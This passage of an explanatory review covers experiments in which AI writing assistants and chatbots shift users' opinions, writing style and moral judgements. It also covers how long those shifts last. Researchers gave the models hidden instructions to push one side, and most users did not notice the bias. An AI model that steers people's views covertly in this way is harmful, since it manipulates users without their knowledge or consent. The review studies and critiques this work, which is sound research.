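Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it. Indian writers moved towards Americans' unaided style more than Americans moved towards Indians', though both shifts were small.

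Similarity scores can't separate style from content, so the leave email is more informative because it doesn't ask people to name a favourite. A simple classifier could tell Indian from American emails 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone, but only 60% when they had AI suggestions. Indian writers' range of vocabulary also rose to match the Americans'. These results suggest that the AI changed people's style, although it could also have influenced the reasons they gave for needing leave.

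The evidence that people chose different things is much weaker. In the festival task, the software always suggested Christmas first, but 5 of 36 Indian participants with AI wrote about it, nearly the same share as the 3 of 24 without AI. Sushi appeared in three Indian participants' essays with AI and in none without. The share choosing an Indian public figure was 44% with AI and 54% without, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups this small. No Indian participant's finished essay was about the first celebrity the software suggested. About half of the Indian participants' text came from suggestions, but most participants seem to have kept typing until the software suggested the person they had in mind.

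What they wrote about their choices did change. One participant writing without AI described Diwali through the worship of the goddess Laxmi, earthen lamps and the worship of cows, while another, using AI, wrote about sweets, gifts, family gatherings and happiness. An analyst could probably still use the AI-assisted essays to find out which festival people prefer, but would learn less about what the festival means to them and would see Indian and American celebrations as more alike than they are.

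Writers are unlikely to notice this loss of variety, because it exists only across a collection of texts. In *The convergence paradox*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use an experiment by Doshi and Hauser to distinguish the effect on individual texts from the effect on the collection. Judges rated individual stories as more creative when writers had access to AI, so each writer could reasonably be pleased with the result, but the stories were also more similar to each other.

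### Why writers endorse the AI version

In the British experiment, writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases. In 52% of those cases, or about a third overall, they said this was because it better reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly lightly. Yet when Röttger and colleagues asked how acceptable it would be for AI to make their politics seem more extreme, the average answer was 35 out of 100.

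Participants may have agreed with the text. Many people find it hard to put an opinion into words, and a model may state a reason they recognise but hadn't managed to express. Convenience doesn't explain the preference well, since participants had already written their own paragraph. Writers also know what they meant, so someone whose opinion is at 70 can read a strongly worded paragraph as a 70, while a stranger who has only the words reads it as a 75.

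Inattention is also plausible, because the participants were paid and had little at stake. The researchers acknowledge that people might check more carefully at work. They tested one version of this idea by warning 499 new writers about what AI tends to do to a text. Some were told that it makes opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or preferred the AI paragraph. Röttger and colleagues take this as evidence against ignorance as the explanation. But writers can't tell from a general warning whether the paragraph on the screen has this fault, and a shift of a few points is hard to see in a single text.

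Another experiment suggests that writers like some of the qualities that come with extremity. The researchers had the models generate several candidate paragraphs, then automatically chose the one closest to the stance readers would probably see in the writer's own text. This cut the increase in extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the chosen paragraphs seemed less confident and less clear than ordinary AI paragraphs. Writers preferred the AI version in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's stance had no clear effect.

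The remaining possibility is that reading the AI paragraph changed the writer's opinion, so that the paragraph did reflect their view by the time they approved it. The experiment can't rule this out, because writers rated their agreement only before they saw the AI text. A second rating afterwards would help, as would a comparison group who wrote alone and also gave two ratings. If the ratings didn't change while the text became more extreme, the first rating would be a better record of the writer's opinion than the text. If the ratings changed with the text, the first rating could be accurate for the writer's opinion before they read the AI paragraph, and the text for their opinion afterwards.

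## Experiments on co-writing and the writer's own opinion

Researchers have to ask people for their opinion after they write with AI to find out whether the writing changed it. In a 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues measured both the stance people took in their writing and the opinion they stated afterwards. AIhub called it the first study to show that writing with an AI tool can sway opinions. A 2026 follow-up also recorded what people thought weeks before they wrote. In both studies, stated opinions moved towards the side the researchers had built the assistant to favour.

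### Social media, for and against

Jakesch and colleagues recruited 1,506 adults in the United States to reply to an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 people to write alone, 508 to write with an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 to write with one that opposed it. Participants had to write at least five sentences, and the average person finished the whole task in about six minutes.

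The assistant ran on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Suggested text appeared about a second and a half after a writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key. To make the suggestions favor one side, the researchers placed a hidden instruction before the writer's text, telling the model to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. This didn't work well enough, because its suggestions followed the writer's view when the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added another hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. Raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the model suggested supported the intended side, compared with 62% when the model only finished a sentence the writer had begun.

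A separate group of 500 people labelled the sentences in the posts. People who wrote alone criticised social media in 38% of their sentences and praised it in 28%. Compared with them, writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good, and writers with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. On the scale from −1 to +1, each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29. The standard deviation was 0.58, so the effect on the writing was *d* = 0.5.

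The researchers delayed the survey question after the writing task so that participants would be less likely to guess what the study was testing. Among people who had written alone, 35% said social media is good for society and 33% said it isn't. Among those who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant shifted answers the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19).

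### Two fifths of the written effect

The two survey effects average 0.205, compared with 0.5 for the text. Measured against its own spread in each case, the change in stated attitudes was about two fifths (0.41) of the change in the text.

This ratio is rough because the written score averages several sentences, which cancels out some random variation, while the survey score is a single answer. Random variation in that answer widens the spread of scores and so lowers *d*. If half the variance in the survey answers were random and the written scores had no random variation, the effect on people's underlying attitudes would be 0.205 × √2 ≈ 0.29, and the ratio would be nearly three fifths.

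The posts also contain words that the model wrote, and some of the shift in the posts may come from text that people accepted without agreeing with it. The 41% therefore does not measure how much of a fixed change in opinion reached the survey.

The survey answers are better evidence than the posts of what people thought before they used the assistant, but the assistant influenced the answers too. If 100 people write with the favourable assistant and then answer the question, about ten more will say yes than if they had written alone.

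### Rushed writers

Participants earned $1.50 each and may have accepted suggestions to finish sooner, but most didn't accept much. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences without any help and 25% jointly with the model, and took 11.5% entirely from it. One in four accepted nothing, while one in ten let the model write more than three quarters of the post.

People who finished their post in under 160 seconds showed a larger written shift (0.38) than average. But those who took four to six minutes, plenty of time for five sentences, still shifted by 0.20 (*d* = 0.34). The comparison is imperfect because participants chose their own pace and accepting suggested text makes a person faster. Haste probably explains part of the written effect, but it doesn't explain the survey result, since ticking "yes" is no quicker than ticking "no".

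### Recollections of an earlier opinion

Most participants didn't notice that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. The suggestions seemed unbalanced to 10% of those who agreed with them and 30% of those who didn't. About 20% of the participants who disagreed with the suggestions believed that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument. Researchers therefore can't rid a survey of AI-influenced answers by asking respondents whether AI influenced them.

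When Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what the study was about, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This low awareness makes it less likely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It is harder to rule out that people who had just written a favourable post gave a favourable answer to be consistent, without believing it any more than before. The survey measured stated attitudes a few minutes after the post, so its results could reflect either a wish to be consistent or a change in belief.

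The researchers also didn't ask for opinions before the writing task, because people who have stated a view may feel committed to it. Group averages can still be compared because participants were randomly assigned, but without an earlier answer nobody can tell which individuals changed their minds. The researchers instead asked participants at the end what they had believed before the discussion.

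The assistant affected these recollections too. Random assignment should have made earlier opinions alike in all groups, yet the recollections differed by 14% of a standard deviation depending on the assistant, about two thirds of the shift in current opinions. People apparently remembered having always been closer to the view they now held, so asking them what they used to think is a poor replacement for a record made at the time. The same problem weakens the finding that people accepted more suggestions from an assistant that agreed with them, because some of those people may have been persuaded during the task.

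### Standardised tests, the death penalty and other topics

In March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published two preregistered experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 participants in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they extended the original design.

| | Jakesch and colleagues (2023) | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, experiment 1 | Williams-Ceci and colleagues, experiment 2 |
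|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,506 | 1,485 | 1,097 |
| Model | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Topic | Social media | Standardised testing in education | Death penalty, felons' voting rights, genetically modified organisms or fracking |
| Earlier opinion | Recalled afterwards | Not measured | Measured weeks before |
| Added comparison | – | A list of the AI's arguments, shown before writing | Warning before writing, or debriefing after it |

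The assistant again suggested text, usually about 24 words at a time, which the writer could accept with the tab key. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example in which a participant is asked whether the death penalty should be illegal. The participant types "In my view", and the assistant continues that it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

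In the experiment on standardised testing, people who used the assistant ended up about 0.45 points closer to its position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who wrote alone. Whether this effect is larger than the one in the social media experiment depends on how much the answers varied. If the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.5 points, *d* would be between 0.3 and 0.45, somewhat larger than the earlier 0.2. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, a preprint of the same study, reports that the views people expressed in their essays also converged on the AI's position.

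The other experiment compared participants' attitudes with their own earlier answers, a baseline the first experiment lacked. People who wrote with AI moved towards the assistant's side, while those who wrote without it didn't move, so writing an essay on the death penalty doesn't shift opinions in this way by itself. The topic also matters, because Jakesch and colleagues had picked social media partly to avoid entrenched views and couldn't say whether an assistant would move opinions on a more divisive issue.

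#### People who accepted nothing

About 30% of participants in the standardised testing experiment accepted none of the suggested words. Dolan reports that even their attitudes shifted, which would mean that reading suggestions is enough to shift attitudes. Williams-Ceci told Dolan, more ambiguously, that attitudes shifted "even including" these participants, and that mere exposure may therefore be enough.

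An average shift of 0.45 points across all participants could arise even if the 30% who accepted nothing didn't shift at all, as long as the other 70% shifted by about 0.64. Only a separate estimate for those who accepted nothing can show whether they shifted. But people who reject every suggestion are not a random group. In the social media experiment, those who disagreed with the assistant accepted less. If the same holds here, people who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position, and comparing them with the whole control group would make their shift look too small. A baseline from weeks earlier avoids this problem by comparing each person with their own earlier answer.

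#### Warnings

Roughly three quarters of participants called the biased suggestions "reasonable and balanced", as Science News reports, so the researchers expected pointing out the bias to help. They told some people about the bias before the writing task and others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift, as Mor Naaman, who led the research, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

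A small benefit could still have gone undetected. With 270 people in each group, for instance, the margin of error for comparing two groups is about 0.17 standard deviations, though a baseline would narrow it. But even a modest benefit would leave most of the shift in place. People who learn that an assistant was biased still don't know which of their reasons came from it, so they have nothing specific to discount. The failed debriefing is also relevant to whether people can consent to such an influence afterward.

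The warnings are further evidence against the idea that participants were trying to please the researchers, because someone who has just read that the assistant is biased would more likely assume the researchers wanted them to resist it.

### How suggestions enter a writer's thinking

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied what happens between a suggestion and the finished text. They had 19 people in the US and UK write about social media with a biased assistant and interviewed them immediately afterwards. They replayed each session on screen, paused it when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the person had been thinking.

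The interviews point to a process with three stages. First, a suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer stops thinking to read it. The writer then decides whether they agree with it, which is much easier than working out what they want to say. Finally, the writer adapts the idea, for example by shortening the sentence or adding a personal story, but usually keeps the point the model introduced.

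Participants often set a low bar for agreeing with a suggestion. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another, unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, accepted a suggested sentence saying that social media is, overall, good for society, but deleted the word "overall". Two participants said that after reading the first few suggestions in full they came to trust the assistant and began accepting text before they had finished reading it. Three found the assistant a constant intrusion, and one of them typed quickly to keep it from interrupting.

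Rejecting a suggestion didn't always remove its influence. A participant who disliked the assistant's praise of social media wrote counterarguments to the points it raised. The essay's stance was still the writer's own, but some of its topics came from the assistant. Participants still felt in full control because they could change or delete anything, although they couldn't choose which ideas the assistant showed them.

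#### Time and topics in 1,291 sessions

Bhat and colleagues then analysed logs from 1,291 writing sessions. The logs come from the 2023 social media experiment, so they help explain its results but don't independently confirm them.

People who wrote with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote alone. Suggestions were on screen for around 110 seconds per session. In a simulation based on the pauses of people who wrote alone, suggestions would have been on screen for 72 seconds. The extra 40 seconds or so probably went into reading and judging suggestions, which fits the interview accounts.

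To trace ideas from the suggestions into the writing, the researchers had a language model sort both into 20 topics. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the finished text in that group. Sentences on this topic that people typed themselves made up 7.5% of their text. Across all topics, the odds that a person wrote about a topic were about four times as high if they had seen a suggestion on it. Counting only words the person typed, the odds were 1.65 times as high.

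Those two odds ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. The model continues whatever the writer has typed, so a person who has already started on addiction will see suggestions about addiction, and the logs can't fully separate this effect from the assistant's influence on the writer. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the problem. Writers with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and writers with the favourable assistant devoted more to staying connected. The assistant clearly changed what people wrote about, but the evidence that it changed the sentences they composed themselves comes more from the interviews.

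### Why opinions follow the text

Jakesch and colleagues call this kind of influence "latent persuasion". A model produces some views more often than others, which makes those views easier to express, and people who express them may come to hold them. Unlike ordinary persuasion, in which somebody composes a message to convince an audience, this can happen without anyone intending it. There are several possible explanations for how it works, and the experiments support some more than others.

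#### New information

The suggestions may have introduced points that people hadn't considered. One interviewee said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that persuasion is the main cause, because posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. If arguments were gradually convincing people, the posts should have leaned further as they went on. This is weak evidence, because the model may have supplied part of the first sentence, and its words count towards the written stance whether or not they convinced the writer.

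The experiment on standardised testing better tests whether the information in the AI's arguments is enough to explain the change in attitudes. Some participants read the arguments as a list before writing without the assistant. Their attitudes moved less than those of people who met the arguments while writing, which suggests that information alone does not explain the whole effect.

But the list also differed from the assistant in that people read it once, perhaps quickly, before they began forming sentences, whereas the assistant's suggestions came back at every pause and continued the person's own words. The study's preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributes the assistant's influence partly to people putting the biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift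 users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, claims only that easier access to the biased information can't fully explain the effect. The comparison supports the abstract's narrower claim but not the preprint's.

#### Social pressure

People often adjust their opinions to meet the expectations of others, and they sometimes treat computers as social partners. In the social media experiment, 84% of participants who shared the assistant's view considered it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those who disagreed with it said it was not knowledgeable. Interviewees took its fluent prose as a sign of expertise.

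Social pressure looks like the weakest of the explanations. Even if participants respected the assistant, it had no name or personality, and their comments didn't suggest that they felt obliged to go along with it. If people were deferring to an expert source, a warning that the source was biased should have weakened the effect, but Williams-Ceci and colleagues saw no sign that it did.

#### Inferring an opinion from one's own writing

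Psychologists have long known that getting people to write or act in favour of a position can move their attitudes towards it. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible reasons. Under self-perception theory, people who lack a firm view work out what they think from what they have done, including what they have just written. Under cognitive dissonance theory, writing something they don't believe makes people uncomfortable, and they relieve the discomfort by changing their belief. Under "biased scanning", arguing for one side brings its reasons to mind, so they are the easiest to recall when people answer the survey question.

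All three fit the finding that an assistant shifted people's opinions more than a list did. They also fit the interviews because, as Bhat and colleagues point out, people are more influenced by arguments they develop themselves, especially when they feel free to choose. Jakesch and colleagues add that the model had a stronger influence on participants who accepted suggestions often, but this result is harder to interpret because those participants were also more likely to have agreed with the assistant in the first place.

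The main difficulty is explaining the people who accepted no suggestions. If their attitudes really shifted as much as everyone else's, they can't have inferred an opinion from accepted suggestions, but they may have inferred one from their own sentences. Someone could reject a suggestion about addiction, write their own paragraph on addiction because the suggestion had brought it to mind, and later judge social media partly by what they wrote. On this account, the assistant influences opinions by changing what people write about, and the wording of its suggestions matters little.

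Williams-Ceci says the experiments weren't designed to identify a single mechanism. A further experiment could randomly assign some people to an assistant whose suggestions they can read but not accept. If their attitudes shifted as far as those of people who could accept text, accepting it would not be necessary for the shift. Another group could write an essay on an unrelated subject while the same arguments appeared at each pause, which would show how much the shift depends on writing about the issue.

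### Assistants without an assigned opinion

In all these experiments, the researchers made the assistant consistently favor one side. Commercial writing assistants usually have no such instruction. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong bias to test whether the effect was possible, and they expect most deployed models to have less definite views.

The difficulty of keeping GPT-3 to its assigned stance suggests that an ordinary assistant might affect people differently. Without the repeated hidden instruction, the model went along with writers who argued strongly for a position. In the British experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the models had no assigned stance, and AI paragraphs made writers seem more extreme. All three models changed readers' impressions in mostly the same ways. If people take their opinions partly from their own text, an ordinary assistant would probably make them surer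 of what they already thought.

Such an effect would be harder to find in survey data than the one in the experiments. Suppose one person rates a policy 30 out of 100 and another rates it 70, and after months of AI-assisted writing they rate it 25 and 75. The average is 50 both times, so a researcher who tracked only the average would conclude that nothing had happened. This is only a prediction, because the British writers gave no second rating.

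An ordinary model's own leanings could matter more when a writer has no settled view. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in *PNAS Nexus* in which popular chatbots' history summaries shifted readers' social and political opinions, even though the questions were neutral and the summaries were accurate. The participants only read the summaries, so the study shows that a model's unprompted leanings can influence people, but not that co-writing adds to that influence.

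Published co-writing experiments that combine an unmodified assistant with a later opinion question are hard to find, and so are null results. The existing evidence also comes from one circle of researchers. Naaman and Jakesch worked on the 2023 experiment, the 2026 experiments and *Reactive Writers*. Preregistration makes it less likely that they chose a favourable analysis afterwards, and the effect has now appeared across three model generations and six topics. But a replication by an unconnected group, with an assistant that people actually use, would add more than testing another topic in the same way.

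None of the experiments measured values, and answers to one question on one issue can't show whether anything more general has changed.

These experiments also can't show what happens over time, because participants used the assistant once, for a few minutes, and gave their opinion in the same sitting. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift was probably transient. However, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with a chatbot was still present a month later, which suggests that AI persuasion can last. Someone who uses a writing assistant every day might accumulate many small shifts in the same direction, or might get used to its suggestions and stop reading them.

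## Experiments with chatbots and how long opinion shifts last

Several research teams have had chatbots argue with people, then surveyed the same people again weeks or months later to measure how long the conversation affected their answers. Whether these conversations change people's values or only their opinions on single issues is a separate question. In most of these experiments, the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade. There is less evidence on ordinary assistance, such as advice about a friendship, and most of it concerns people's attitudes to chatbots themselves.

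### Conspiracy beliefs after two months

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known early study with a follow-up. In it, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons with evidence against them. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months", according to a passage quoted by Nieman Lab.

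These figures may need some adjustment. The study's public archive, *Data from* (2024), has included correction files since September 2026. According to its updated description, the main analyses use 2,044 believers with complete ratings from before and after the conversation.

The chatbot's counterevidence seems to have caused the effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test in which the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. A belief about whether something happened may also be easier to change permanently than an opinion about what a government should do, because the person can remember a specific fact that contradicts the belief.

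### Political opinions after one month and ten months

Carry-over is the fraction of an opinion shift that remains after a stated interval. If $S_0$ is the gap between the persuaded group and a control group straight after the conversation, and $S_t$ is the same gap at a later time $t$, then

$$\text{carry-over}(t) = \frac{S_t}{S_0}$$

A control group matters because opinions also change with the news. If everyone becomes more supportive of a policy over the summer, the gap between the treatment and control groups stays the same.

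*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that 36% to 42% of the opinion shift remained after a month. The lower figure is for conversations about ten British policy issues, and the higher one is for a much wider set of issues. Both figures come from the GPT-4o part of a 29,560-person study and include only people who answered both the initial and follow-up surveys. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

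A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), covers a much longer interval. It compared several leading models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes without being told whether their partner was human, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 people, just over two thirds of those in the policy experiments, rated the same policies once more.

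| Experiment | People | Interval | Immediate shift | Later shift | Carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy beliefs (Costello and colleagues) | 2,190 at the start | 2 months | About 20% less belief | Undiminished | About 100% |
| UK policies, GPT-4o (*The Levers of Political Persuasion*) | Part of a study of 29,560 | 1 month | – | – | 36% and 42% |
| UK policies, AI persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | 2,782 across all groups | 5–10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
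| UK policies, human persuaders (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Same 2,782 | 5–10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

The 14% is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the later shift runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, which puts the carry-over at roughly 3% to 26%. The shift from human persuaders was no longer distinguishable from zero, but its interval is just as wide, so the data don't establish that people keep a larger share of the shift when the persuader is an AI. The researchers also hadn't preregistered the follow-up.

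An earlier result looks less durable. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test of spoken conversations about party preference, with over 3,800 people in US states without close Senate races. One week later, the effect of the AI conversations was only 0.8%. The card gives the immediate effect only as 65% of the effect of human conversations, so readers can't calculate what share of it remained after a week.

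#### A fast loss and a slow remainder

Most of an opinion shift probably fades in the first weeks, and a small remainder then lasts. A constant rate of fading doesn't fit both the one-month figure of 39% and the ten-month figure of 14%. If people kept 39% of a shift after one month and went on losing it at that rate, less than 0.01% would remain after ten months. A constant rate that left 14% after ten months would have left about 82% after one. This is a rough inference, since the two experiments used different models and participants.

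The remaining shift averaged 1.9 points, which could mean that most people kept a little of the original shift or that a small group kept nearly all of it.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people telling researchers what they want to hear can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. I think that's right for the part that lasted. But some of the 86% that didn't last could have been politeness or a wish to seem consistent, and the same is possible in the autocomplete experiments.

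The researchers also expected AI persuasion to fade faster than human persuasion. The models sent long messages almost instantly, which left people little time to think of objections, and earlier psychological research had found that opinions adopted without much scrutiny tend not to last. But opinion shifts carried over at least as much after AI persuasion as after human persuasion.

Changes in behaviour didn't last as long as changes in opinion. In another experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a control conversation. When the same people received a new £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

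The time since a person last discussed a subject with a chatbot matters a great deal to a researcher collecting opinions on it. An answer given the same afternoon could be off by 13 points, and one given the next year by two. But these figures are for people who had one conversation with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, using the prompt that had worked best in earlier research. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the shift or add to it.

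### Moral judgements and a two-week follow-up

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested moral judgments, which are closer to values. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight short scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral the act was, from 1 to 9, and then rated how much punishment it deserved.

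After each scenario, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. If the participant had rated the act above 5, the chatbot's hidden instructions were to bring up mitigating factors, such as pressure on the person or harm that could be undone. If the rating was below 5, it was to bring up factors that made the act worse, such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. In the other four rounds, a second chatbot made small talk about subjects like cats and dogs. Participants rated each scenario again right after the chat, and 47 of them rated the scenarios once more 14 to 16 days later.

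| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot pushed for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (same 26) | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Small talk (same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Chatbot pushed for a more lenient view (all 47) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Small talk (all 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first three rows cover the 26 people whom the chatbot had pushed in both directions on different scenarios. Teng and colleagues report effect sizes of *d* = 1.58 for the immediate stricter shift and 0.74 for the lenient one. The usual calculation gives about 0.95 and 0.45. Even these are inflated, because ratings on only one side of 5 can vary less.

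Taken at face value, the carry-over is about 120% in the strict direction and over 130% in the lenient one. The abstract says the effect grew stronger, though neither change between the second and third ratings was statistically significant. In the political experiments, by contrast, most of the shift disappeared within a month. An effect that grows after the conversation ends needs another explanation, and the way the experiment sorted its participants could provide one.

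#### Regression to the mean

Suppose a student usually thinks the teacher with the ruler deserves about a 7, but one day she is annoyed, answers quickly, and presses 8. If she rates the scenario again two weeks later, she'll probably give a lower number even if nobody has talked to her about it. Across many people, very high first ratings are more often above the person's usual rating than below it, and the reverse is true of very low ones. Second ratings therefore tend to be closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

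In a simple model, if $m$ is the average rating and $r$ is the correlation between first and second ratings, the expected second rating is

$$\text{expected second rating} = m + r\,(\text{first rating} - m)$$

With $m = 5.5$ and $r = 0.7$, the expected second rating is 6.9 after a first rating of 7.5, and 3.9 after a first rating of 3.2, even if no persuasion takes place.

Regression to the mean is a concern in this experiment because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where they would also drift without persuasion. In the model, regression alone would bring the lenient group to its two-week average of 6.97 if $r$ were about 0.74. It would bring the strict group to 4.67 only if $r$ were about 0.36, which would mean that people's answers were very unstable. Regression could therefore plausibly explain the whole lasting change in the lenient direction, but it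 is a less plausible explanation for the change in the strict direction.

The steady control average doesn't rule this out, because it mixes high and low ratings. If two scenarios that nobody discussed were rated 8 and 3, then with $r = 0.7$ they would move to 7.25 and 3.75. Both ratings would regress toward the mean, but their average would stay at 5.5.

The paper's overall "persuasion index" has the same weakness. For the discussed scenarios, it counts both a fall in a high rating and a rise in a low one as positive, so regression to the mean adds to the score. For the control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative, so regression largely cancels out.

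#### The split control group

Teng and colleagues address the objection in their supplement by splitting the control ratings at 5, so that high ratings are compared with high and low with low. During the five-minute conversation, neither set of control ratings changed significantly, while the ratings of discussed scenarios moved in the direction the chatbot pushed. This is good evidence that the chatbot had an immediate effect.

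The researchers' argument that the persuasion lasted two weeks is weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high control ratings fell significantly (p = 0.005), which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean, while the ratings the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same.

But if one group's ratings fall while the other's stay the same, the gap that the chatbot opened has narrowed. The persuaded ratings may have held steady because the chatbot's influence wore off, which raised them, while regression lowered them by about as much. Comparing the first and last ratings, with the control ratings split at 5, would settle this, but the supplement doesn't give that comparison. For low ratings, the difference between the two groups' later changes wasn't significant (p = 0.12).

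A future experiment could avoid the problem by choosing the chatbot's direction at random, regardless of a participant's first rating. Among people who started at 7, some would hear arguments for leniency and others for strictness. Regression to the mean would affect both groups equally, and any gap between them two weeks later would be due to the chatbot.

#### Punishment

There is only weak evidence that the conversations also changed what punishments participants wanted, as they might have if their effect was general. The punishment index was higher for discussed scenarios than for control ones straight after the conversation (p = 0.026), but not two weeks later (p = 0.62). When the chatbot argued for leniency, punishment ratings didn't change significantly at any point. When it argued for strictness, they rose from 3.23 to 3.94 and then 4.25, and only the last differed significantly from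 the first.

Teng and colleagues point out that the chatbot's instructions concerned immorality, which people judge separately from punishment. Someone can decide that a rude husband behaved worse than they first thought without wanting anyone to punish him. So the punishment results don't show that the moral judgements were shallow, but they give little support for a broad change.

#### One scenario or a value

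The paper's title says that moral values changed, but participants rated particular acts. Someone who cares about fairness may rate the manager's favouritism at 8, learn that his own boss was pressuring him, and lower the rating to 7. That person now sees this case differently but may care about fairness as much as before.

A change in the value should also affect scenarios that the chatbot never mentioned. Participants rated four of those, and the average barely moved immediately after the small talk. This is weak evidence against a wider change, because the chatbot pushed many people towards strictness on one scenario and leniency on another, so any spillover could have cancelled out. A stronger test would push each person in one direction throughout, then give them new scenarios and a values questionnaire weeks later.

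Because participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, Teng and colleagues also conclude that the participants were unaware of the influence. That doesn't follow, since a person can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. But the finding does suggest that people wouldn't flag these ratings as unusual if a researcher collected them.

The experiment changed the value-level data it collected, at least for a few minutes, but it is still unclear whether it changed participants' values. A developer who used the second ratings as training data would record more tolerance of favouritism than participants had expressed five minutes earlier. That error would be much the same whether or not their values had changed.

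### Five days of relationship advice

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied something more like everyday use, where chatbots don't usually have instructions to change someone's moral judgement. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days about relationship topics such as setting boundaries or repairing a strained friendship. They randomly assigned people to a chatbot that had no background information about them, one that received summaries of their earlier conversations, or one that received a profile based on a long questionnaire.

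In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot from session to session, by about 0.15 points a day, and found it more competent and useful. They also described their conversations as more intimate and became more willing to follow its advice. Their ratings of how appropriate its responses were didn't change.

People judged the chatbot more useful on the fifth day than on the first, but they didn't find its responses any more appropriate. Part of a chatbot's rating may therefore reflect how long the rater has been using chatbots.

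By the end, participants also agreed more readily that it is acceptable to tell an AI system intimate things (up 0.74 points), to seek friendship (0.47) or care (0.45) from a chatbot, and to ask one for advice (0.17). Comfort with asking other people for advice fell among those who had used the chatbot without personal information or the one with memory, but comfort with asking friends and experts held steady among those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile.

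Personalisation otherwise had less effect than repetition. It didn't make people feel closer to the chatbot, and by the end both personalised groups were slightly less convinced than the other groups that asking chatbots for advice is acceptable.

The study had no group without a chatbot, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of answering similar questions five days in a row. About one in ten participants dropped out, and those who disliked the chatbot may have been more likely to leave. The last measurements came right after the fifth conversation, so the study can't show how much of any effect lasted.

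The researchers measured attitudes to AI and to seeking advice, and none of the reported outcomes concerned political opinions or moral values. The topics were personal enough that they could conceivably affect some values, such as how much a person thinks friends owe each other. But people don't accept everything a chatbot tells them. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment on moral advice in which people often rejected an AI system's recommendation when it was poorly justified.

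### A month of practice with fake news

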